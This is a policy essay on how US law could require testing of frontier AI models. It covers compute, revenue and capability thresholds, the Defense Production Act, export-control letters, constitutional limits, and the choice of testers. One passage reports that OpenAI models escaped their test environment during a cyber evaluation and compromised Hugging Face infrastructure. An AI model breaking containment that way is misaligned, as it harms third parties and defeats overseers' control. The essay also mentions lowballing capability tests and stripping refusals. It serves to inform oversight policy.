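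In a letter to President Trump in May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed covering any developer that spends $100 million a year on compute for training frontier models, or any frontier developer with $500 million in annual AI revenue. It targeted developers because, it argued, a system's abilities now come from the model together with the software and computing power around it, so a threshold based on the model alone soon goes out of date. By August the group had narrowed its proposal. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover only developers that both spend $100 million a year on training and have a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, although the regulator would have to review the compute figure on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

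Spending thresholds cover well-funded laboratories that have no customers, but developers can dispute how to count the spending. A company that owns its chips might record $70 million in electricity and depreciation for a run that would cost a renter $130 million. The total also depends on whether failed experiments are counted. Michigan's bill would cover a model that cost over $5 million if its developer had also spent more than $100 million on models in the past year. CSIS thinks the drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, though the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more.

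In June, Anthropic (2026) suggested requiring tests for models that used more than 10^25 operations, if the developer has $500 million in AI revenue or spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the lower threshold would probably cover many of its own products. The rule would also cover Anthropic's largest competitors but exempt small companies.

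### Measured capability and official designation

A capability threshold selects models by the abilities that worry the government. Executive Order 14409 uses one based on a classified cyber benchmark. Latham & Watkins reports that the Treasury, the War Department (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security set the score at which a model counts as covered. Even a small, cheap model would be covered if it were superb at hacking. Because the threshold is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

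If a capability score decides which models must be tested, someone has to run a first test to get that score. A developer that runs it itself can get a low score by putting little effort into it. Even with a serious effort, a score near the threshold is uncertain. Suppose the threshold is 40 solved tasks out of 100 and a model solves 37. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28 to 46, so the model could easily reach the threshold on a second set of equally hard tasks.

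In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability. The proposal would have CAISI develop them later with the companies it would evaluate. The lack of agreed methods is a good reason not to make a single score the only trigger for mandatory testing yet, but a weaker reason to avoid capability tests altogether, since testers would need the same methods for models that qualified by compute or revenue.

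Letting officials designate models individually avoids the need for a formula. The EU's AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it considers the model a systemic risk. Officials can therefore cover a small model that is surprisingly capable, and a company can't avoid designation just by using less compute in training. But officials first have to know that the model exists, and a developer can't be sure in advance that its model won't be designated.

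Companies' views of designation will depend heavily on who designates the models. After the export controls of June 2026, a developer on bad terms with the administration would have reason to prefer a numerical threshold, even a strict one. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested recusal rules for reviewers whose agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. Published criteria and a right of appeal would also help, though they would slow the process somewhat.

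### Three developers under eight rules

Three invented developers show how much depends on the choice. None has trained a larger model than the one described.

The large laboratory used 4.8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 3.2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, for a total of 8 × 10^25. It earns $6 billion a year from AI and spends $3 billion on training. The start-up trained a stronger model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It has $20 million in revenue, spent $400 million on training last year and has spent $600 million on AI over three years. The foreign publisher released an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. It has $300 million in AI revenue and spends $150 million a year on training and $250 million on AI research and development overall.

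Assume the first two models would pass the classified cyber threshold. The publisher's model would fall short of it but is very good at virology.

| Rule | Large laboratory | Start-up | Foreign publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: over 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered, if offered in the EU | Covered, if offered in the EU |
| S.B. 53: over 10^26; main duties above $500 million revenue | Not covered | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
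| June House draft: over 10^26 and $50 million revenue; main duties above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text: over 10^26; main duties depend on revenue and spending | Not covered | Lighter duties only | Not covered |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May: $100 million training compute or $500 million AI revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered on paper |
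| Americans for Responsible Innovation, August: 10^26 and $100 million training spending | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic, June: over 10^25, and $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14409: classified cyber score | Eligible for voluntary review | Eligible for voluntary review | Not eligible |

The compute and revenue conditions each look sensible separately, but together they would exempt all three from the main duties under S.B. 53 and both House texts. The laboratory has more than enough revenue but used 20% less compute than the threshold, while the start-up used enough compute but has too little revenue.

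The August proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover the start-up but not the laboratory, and Anthropic's proposal would do the reverse, although both aim at a small group of powerful developers. Each developer would have a strong reason to lobby against the proposal that covers it. The EU's rule and the May letter cover all three, but they also cover more companies that might resist.

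A two-stage rule could reduce the damage from a badly chosen cutoff. Developers above a fairly low compute or spending threshold would notify the government and submit their models to a short screening test, and only models with worrying results would get the full examination. This would cover even the laboratory that trains efficiently and the start-up that lacks customers. The rule would still need a screening test that is hard to game and covers biology as well as hacking.

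### Models used only inside the company

If testing is required only before public release, a developer can use a model internally before it is tested. Staff may give an internal model fewer safeguards and more access to important systems than a released model would have. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, starts using it to write company code in February, and plans to release it in September. A 30-day review before release would begin in August, after six months of internal use.

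In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The paper also notes recent assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. A pre-release test could not have prevented the incident, because it happened during testing. Rules on how developers isolate models under test would have been more useful.

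Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal duties to cover internal use of models as well as their release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would partly do this. Its definition of "deploy" requires making the model available to a third party, so developers could wait until then to publish their report on a model. Large developers would still have to send the Commerce Department a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. Outside assessors would also examine internal use at very large developers.

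Developers reasonably object to testing every internal version, since they make new ones constantly and holding each for a month would nearly halt research. Regular inspections, with an extra test when a model first gets broad access to company systems, would interfere much less but would miss some short-lived versions.

### Modified versions of tested models

Developers change models after release, and most changes don't justify repeating a biological trial. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is close to circular, because whether a new assessment is due depends partly on whether one is necessary. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write clearer criteria.

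Counting training operations can detect some modifications to a model. If the laboratory trained its model with another 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would rise from 8 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26, crossing the American threshold. Connecting the old version to better hacking tools would use no training operations, yet could improve its performance more than the extra training would. A rule about modifications therefore has to cover new tools and new kinds of access.

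A different problem arises when outsiders modify a model. A hospital software company might take an open-weight model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and add 10^21 of its own, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original. The American definitions add later training to the original run, so a strict reading could make this company a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid that result by generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, or 5 × 10^25 operations in this case. S.B. 1047 would have created a separate tier for models that cost at least $10 million to fine-tune.

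Both approaches spare small companies but miss dangerous changes that require little compute. Removing a model's refusals, for example, can take very little. The better safeguard is to test the original model with its refusals weakened, so that the result accounts for what a later user might do. For minor updates, the EU's code of practice lets a developer skip the outside evaluator if the model is similar enough to one already considered safe. An American law could do the same for an update that changed only the safeguards.

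### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a good reason to test the model again, even if the developer has been selling access to it for months. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can count as a substantial modification.

Open-weight models may also warrant a lower threshold. But many of their publishers are small companies or universities that can't pay for a long evaluation, and researchers and cyber defenders benefit from being able to inspect the models. A lower threshold would be easier to defend if the government tested these models at its own expense. Open-weight developers would probably still oppose any rule that let a regulator hold back publication.

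Mandatory testing is hardest to enforce against foreign publishers. The FRONTIER Act covers models in "interstate or foreign commerce", but a publisher with no American office can ignore a fine and leave its files on a server abroad. Congress could impose legal duties on American companies that host or sell access to the model. This would limit commercial use, but people could still download the model.

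### Naming the threats in law

A statute can list the dangers that tests must cover or leave the list to an agency. Executive Order 14409 names only cyber abilities, so it leaves out the publisher's virology model. In its May letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation called the focus on cybersecurity warranted but asked the administration to add chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

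The group's August proposal would write five subjects into law: those weapons, offensive hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. The regulator could add subjects but not remove them, so a new administration couldn't quietly stop testing for biological weapons. Manipulation is the riskiest subject politically, because opponents could portray a test for it as government supervision of speech. A list limited to weapons and cyberattacks would be easier to pass, and Congress could leave the individual tests to the regulator.

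The FRONTIER Act's July text takes the statutory approach, and its wording would affect disputes like the one over Fable. It covers help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information only if it is publicly accessible in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence in June, that other AI models could do the same thing, probably wouldn't be enough under this definition. The company would have to show that the information was available from an ordinary public source or that the possible harm fell below the bill's threshold.

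## Finding the legal power to require a test

Once officials know which models they want to test, they need a legal power to make developers cooperate. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do, but it can't provide that power by itself, because an agency can impose duties on a private company only where Congress has authorized it. Presidents have therefore relied on the government's bargaining power as a customer and on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, chiefly one on wartime production and one on exports. They can also ask Congress for a new law, which is slower.

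### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defense. Title I lets the government require companies to accept its contracts and fill its orders first. Title III lets it fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Section 705, in Title VII, matters most for testing because it lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect a company's records, "premises or property" (quoted by the Commerce Department in the Federal Register, 2024).

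The Act defines national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used it well outside the arms industry. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, gives the example of natural gas supplies for California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, objects that the Act has become an all-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. But officials have mostly used Section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, including one of artificial intelligence in 1994.

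### The 2023 reporting duty and its repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used section 705 in a new way. It gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). These were large general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

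Developers had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of red-team tests. These tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

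The order mainly required developers to report, though people often describe it as a duty to test. In its later proposal for a permanent rule, the Commerce Department asked for the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted". A developer that had run no tests could have said so and still released its model, because the order included no power to stop a release.

Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. The survey collected information only once, so in September the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reporting. A company planning a large enough training run in the next six months would have had to notify Commerce, answer its questions within 30 days and answer any follow-up questions within seven. Bullock noted that the department could also ask about topics not listed in the rule.

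Republicans objected that Biden was using an emergency law in peacetime. Representative Jay Obernolte told the commerce secretary in June 2024 that Congress had meant the Act for wartime munitions supply, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one, because nothing in the Act limits section 705 to one-off surveys and its definition of national defense extends well beyond munitions. He also quoted James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who had called the section "clearly written" and its authority "strong". The companies with the best standing to sue did not oppose reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted Commerce to collect only standardised information relevant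 to national security.

Bullock was probably right, although no court ever decided the point. Commerce had carefully tied its questions to the defense industry, arguing, for instance, that the armed forces needed to know whether they could rely on these models. That argument would be weaker for a test meant only to find out whether a chatbot could help a member of the public grow a pathogen.

Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, calling the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation, CIO Dive reported. Commerce had not finished its rule, which the policy database AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists only as a proposal. The duty therefore ended without a vote, a hearing or a lawsuit. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency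 normally has to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons. But Congress can cancel recent rules by a simple majority, so the new Congress could have cancelled any rule Commerce finished in late 2024.

### What remains of the Act's power

Repealing the order left section 705 intact. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump cited the Defense Production Act as one of the laws that already let the government deal with AI threats. Experts cautioned that nobody had tested such laws against frontier models. That is true of the Act's stronger powers, but Commerce successfully used the information power on AI developers in January 2024.

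The power may expire soon. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the few provisions that would remain in force. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap bill moved it again, to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and Trump signed the bill in early September, according to McKinnon's *Republicans Preemptively Avoid Midterm Government Shutdown* (2026).

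In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. Even the higher fine would equal only about nine minutes of revenue for a laboratory that takes in $6 billion a year. The Act's main deterrent is that an executive who wilfully refuses could spend up to a year in prison.

The government might be able to get testers access to a model under Title I of the Defense Production Act, though awkwardly, by placing a priority order that the developer would have to fill before other customers' orders. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, considers this power well established for products a company already sells. But Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, which arguably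 includes an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. The government's case would be weaker still if the company had to train that version specially. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software for unlocking iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those requests, though the FBI was relying on a much vaguer statute than the Defense Production Act.

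Title I also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. A government lawyer might stretch those words to cover holding back a release. Presidents have barely used allocation since the Korean War, so it is hard to know whether a court would accept that reading.

### How an export-control letter works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually names the items or buyers in public regulations, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce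 has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

The letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was much broader. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave any foreign national access without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick said he was worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he cited deals with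 those services, but the ban covered all foreign nationals, including those with no ties to military intelligence.

Commerce could claim authority over people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on US soil as an export to that person's home country. It is legally unclear whether using a model counts as a release, because someone who prompts Anthropic's Fable receives an answer while the model's weights stay on the company's servers.

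Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a good case that access to the model is not an export. In 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that foreign users might copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

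Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, offers Commerce a better argument. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include a model's instructions for building a hacking tool. Commerce would still have to show why it banned all access instead of only dangerous answers. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it presumably wouldn't have done if existing law clearly covered such access.

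A court nearly had to decide whether the order exceeded the export statute. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its product on Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing that it did, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so future challengers will have to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

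Such a letter is a poor tool for routine testing because it restricts who may receive a model but doesn't require anyone to examine it. American criminals can keep using a dangerous model, while the developer's own foreign engineers, who might be able to fix it, lose access. The letter also sets no standard the developer could meet to have the restriction lifted. A developer that had already published its weights might not be covered at all, since the rules exempt widely distributed software. And because each letter goes to one company, people can easily suspect officials of retaliation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

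The letter did give Commerce bargaining power. When Lutnick eased the restriction on 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce could presumably also make testing a condition of a licence. But each deal would be private, and the secretary could change or cancel it with another letter.

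### Conditions on government purchases

An agency needs no new statute to require tests before it buys an AI system. The War Department already vets its suppliers closely. It spent 18 months examining Anthropic before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

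Purchasing conditions apply only to companies that want the business, and a developer with billions in revenue can easily give up $100 million a year. The government may also be buying a different product from the one the public uses. National security agencies use Claude Gov, whose safeguards differ from those of the public model, so testing one might reveal little about the other. The conditions are also easy to change. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered by memorandum that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

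Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. Otherwise, he threatened, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which implied that it was a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to compel its services, which implied that it was essential to national security. After the company still refused, he and Trump banned it from federal work and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military.

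On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the supply chain statute. But the court accepted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. A rule that an agency will buy only tested models should therefore be lawful. If officials punished the developer of an untested model by cutting it off from its private customers, they would repeat what the court struck down.

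States can use the same approach. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites California's new certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state as an example of how a standard written for one purpose can quickly become what the wider market expects.

### What only Congress can provide

Congress can regulate AI models sold across state lines, much as it regulates drugs and aircraft. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test, and possibly license, advanced models. A statute could specify in advance what access testers get and what happens after a bad result. It would also be much harder to undo than Biden's order. A president who opposed testing could still deprive the testing body of money, leave its top jobs vacant or decline to enforce the law, but the requirement would remain in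 law and the next president could enforce it.

The major questions doctrine is another reason to go to Congress. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A quarterly report under section 705 costs little to produce, and the statute expressly allows the president to require reports. An approval system for the whole AI industry, based on export rules or the Defense Production Act's allocation power, would be far more vulnerable to a challenge under the doctrine.

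A statute that clearly delegates the power to require tests would answer this objection, because the doctrine concerns what Congress has delegated and doesn't limit what Congress itself may do. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about approval systems but warns that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress would have to put the main powers in the statute itself and give the agency a faster way to update the details.

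### Whether testing restricts speech

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and courts distrust it more than they distrust punishment after the speech. A developer could argue that a law forbidding a model's release until it passes a test is a prior restraint.

The argument has some support. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a licence before he could publish an encryption program. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech, as did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In a later challenge to export controls on files for 3D-printed guns, the government argued that the case was moot because the arms-export rules no longer covered the files (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department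 of State et al*, US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). With Legion's suit gone as well, these cases offer little binding law on whether such controls violate the First Amendment.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms as speech, but probably not its weights. That seems sensible, since people don't read weights to learn what someone thinks. They also expect courts to protect text that people write with a model's help, so a ban on releasing a model could still burden users' speech.

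Some argue that even if a model is speech, an approval rule would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow with enough procedural protection. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, get prompt court review, and bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. A testing law could copy this by setting a fixed deadline, after which the developer may release the model unless the government persuades a judge to block the release.

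Mark and Scher favour restricting dangerous models and may be a little optimistic. A biological test checks whether a model will tell people certain facts, which a court could see as regulating content. A cyber test, in which the model tries to break into a practice network, looks more like testing a machine. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because releasing one means publishing a file. But a law that requires a test and leaves the release date to the developer avoids most of this dispute, because it doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

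Reporting duties raise a different objection, that the government is forcing a company to speak. Courts have tolerated such duties when the company reports facts to a regulator. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings confidentially to the securities regulator. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that covers California blocked a requirement that online businesses assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material, even though those reports went to the state and not to the public. A testing law is therefore safer if it requires companies to report scores, methods and transcripts, and leaves the government to judge how dangerous the model is.

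### Searches and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), however, courts have generally accepted demands for test results if the agency has the authority, the request isn't too vague and the information is relevant.

Entering a company's premises is harder to justify. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), officials may inspect "closely regulated" industries without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, warrantless inspection is necessary, and a statute limits the inspectors' discretion. But in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused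 to add hotels. The AI industry has almost no history of regulation, so it would have trouble qualifying.

Congress can avoid that argument by letting a developer take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before any penalty applies, as the Court required for hotel records in *Patel*. A 30-day capability test doesn't depend on surprise, and testers can often do it remotely, without entering the building. Unannounced checks on how a company uses a model internally would be easier to challenge in court.

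The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when assessing rivals' products. Whether this was a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted each batch. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted then could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell pesticides.

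A testing law could use the same exchange, but a later case limits it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of a grower's crop, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A model that needs testing because it might help someone build a weapon is surely closer to a pesticide. Developers would have a stronger claim if officials published their secrets or passed them to a competitor, because the secrets keep most of their value as long as testers don't disclose them. Even a successful claim would usually lead to compensation rather than an order stopping the test.

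The same amendment guarantees due process. Mark and Scher consider this a negligible problem for approval systems if the law clearly defines what a developer is entitled to and when. Officials can still fail to provide due process. In the Anthropic ruling, the government lost partly because it held no hearing and could not show that it had lacked time for one.

### Which duty is safest in court

A duty to report test results confidentially carries the least legal risk. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act probably supports it as long as Congress keeps that act in force, and the leading developers accepted the idea in 2024. But it gives the government only the results of tests that companies choose to run.

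A duty to submit to government tests needs a clearer legal basis. The words "inspect" and "property" in section 705 might cover running a model, but a developer could reasonably argue that Congress had factories in mind. A new statute imposing this duty would probably survive a legal challenge if it protected secrets and let developers object before being penalized, especially if it also left them free to release the model.

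A duty to obtain approval is the most open to legal challenge, because a slow regulator would keep a lawful product off the market by doing nothing. A power to block a release after a bad result is easier to defend. Congress could let officials impose a short emergency hold and make them justify any extension to a judge, with classified evidence if necessary. No court has directly ruled on any of these powers. The 2026 cases concerned retaliation and exports, so predictions about mandatory testing still rest on rulings about films, hotels, pesticides and raisins.

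## Choosing who runs the tests and how far to trust the results

A testing law needs capable testers, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Lawmakers could let developers test their own models while an outsider checks the work. They could also give the job to licensed private auditors, a civilian agency such as CAISI, or an intelligence agency such as the NSA.

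| Who tests | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Cost to the public | Likely sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, with an outside check | Knows the model best, but lacks classified weapons data | Weakest | Fastest, because tests can start during training | Very low | Anyone who doubts that a company will delay its own product |
| Licensed private auditor | Uneven, with few qualified firms | Depends on who pays and who chooses | Slow to set up, then fairly quick | Low if developers pay | People who remember failures of financial auditing |
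| Civilian agency | Good, if it can hire from the laboratories | Separate from developers, but not from the White House | Limited by staff | $10 million a year now, perhaps $100 million if properly funded | People who fear political interference |
| Intelligence agency | Strong on hacking and secret threats, weaker on biology | Separate from developers, but closed to the public | Quick on cyber, slower where staff need clearances | Mostly hidden in classified budgets | Foreign customers, civil-liberties groups and companies in dispute with the government |

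### Developers' own tests with an outside check

A developer already has the version of the model without safeguards, and it knows which tools bring out the model's best performance. An outsider can read the transcripts afterwards, rerun some of the tests and ask what the developer left out.

However, the outsider can easily miss that the developer's tests were too weak. If the developer gave the model ten attempts at each hacking task and a criminal would give it a thousand, the transcripts could be accurate and the result could still understate what the criminal could do with the model. The outsider therefore needs the right to run new tests as well as check old ones.

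The company also decides how many people it employs to look for risks that could delay its products. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether the change weakened the tests.

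CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have both tested frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore overstated the problem in September when it said that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by developers or by vendors they select. But when government testers don't publish their findings, customers mostly have to rely on the company's account.

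### Licensed private auditors

Private auditors appeal to people who want outside scrutiny without a large new agency. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would use them for the very largest developers, and *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, collects reactions to the bill. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up with a technology that changes faster than any fixed rule. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought that outside evaluation would build capacity quickly and show what laboratories do internally. A sponsor's press release can be expected to print praise, but this one also includes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute's request that Congress clarify some of the auditing provisions.

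In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's proposed federal rules, Khan (2026) doubts that private auditors are the obvious choice. The government uses accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. With only about five frontier laboratories, officials could do the work directly, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Khan also points out that there is not yet a meaningful pool of firms qualified to audit frontier AI.

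This argument is strong for pre-release tests, which are limited in number and may need classified data, but weaker for checks on how a company uses its models internally, because those go on all year and cover many versions. Khan accepts that the number of assessments could grow and that a mix of government and private assessors would be reasonable.

If Congress uses private auditors, it has to decide who pays them. A developer that hires its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems, which gives an auditor with only five possible clients a reason to report fewer. Khan mentions two standard remedies, rotating auditors and having someone independent select them.

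The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to developers, and fund the system through fees from companies that opt in. Developers would still pay for the audits but couldn't choose a lenient auditor. The opt-in is a weakness, because the developers most worried about an audit have the most reason to stay out. A mandatory fee would fix that, though it would be harder to pass.

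Someone also has to accredit the auditors, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI do it. That would give a small agency another job before it had enough people for its main one. Khan adds that if CAISI also gives grants to new auditing organisations, as OpenAI suggests, its choices will shape which methods and firms survive.

Access matters as much as independence. To test capabilities, an auditor needs the model with its refusals weakened, enough computing power for many attempts, and staff who can explain odd results. OpenAI's proposed annual audit would mostly check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, not what its models can do. Khan notes that the audit wouldn't show whether the company's public report was complete or its redactions justified. A company with undemanding rules could pass every year. The same could happen with the auditors six companies have promised to hire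 by 31 December, unless the auditors' contracts cover the models themselves.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An auditor also depends on employees who feel free to talk. In July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

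OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason, Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

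Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he never learned what he had done wrong. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies, as part of work to ensure that advanced AI can still be monitored. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

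The link to METR therefore comes from Korbak, and OpenAI's short statement doesn't explain or settle it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality policy while sincerely trying to help an evaluator, especially if nobody has written down what the evaluator may see.

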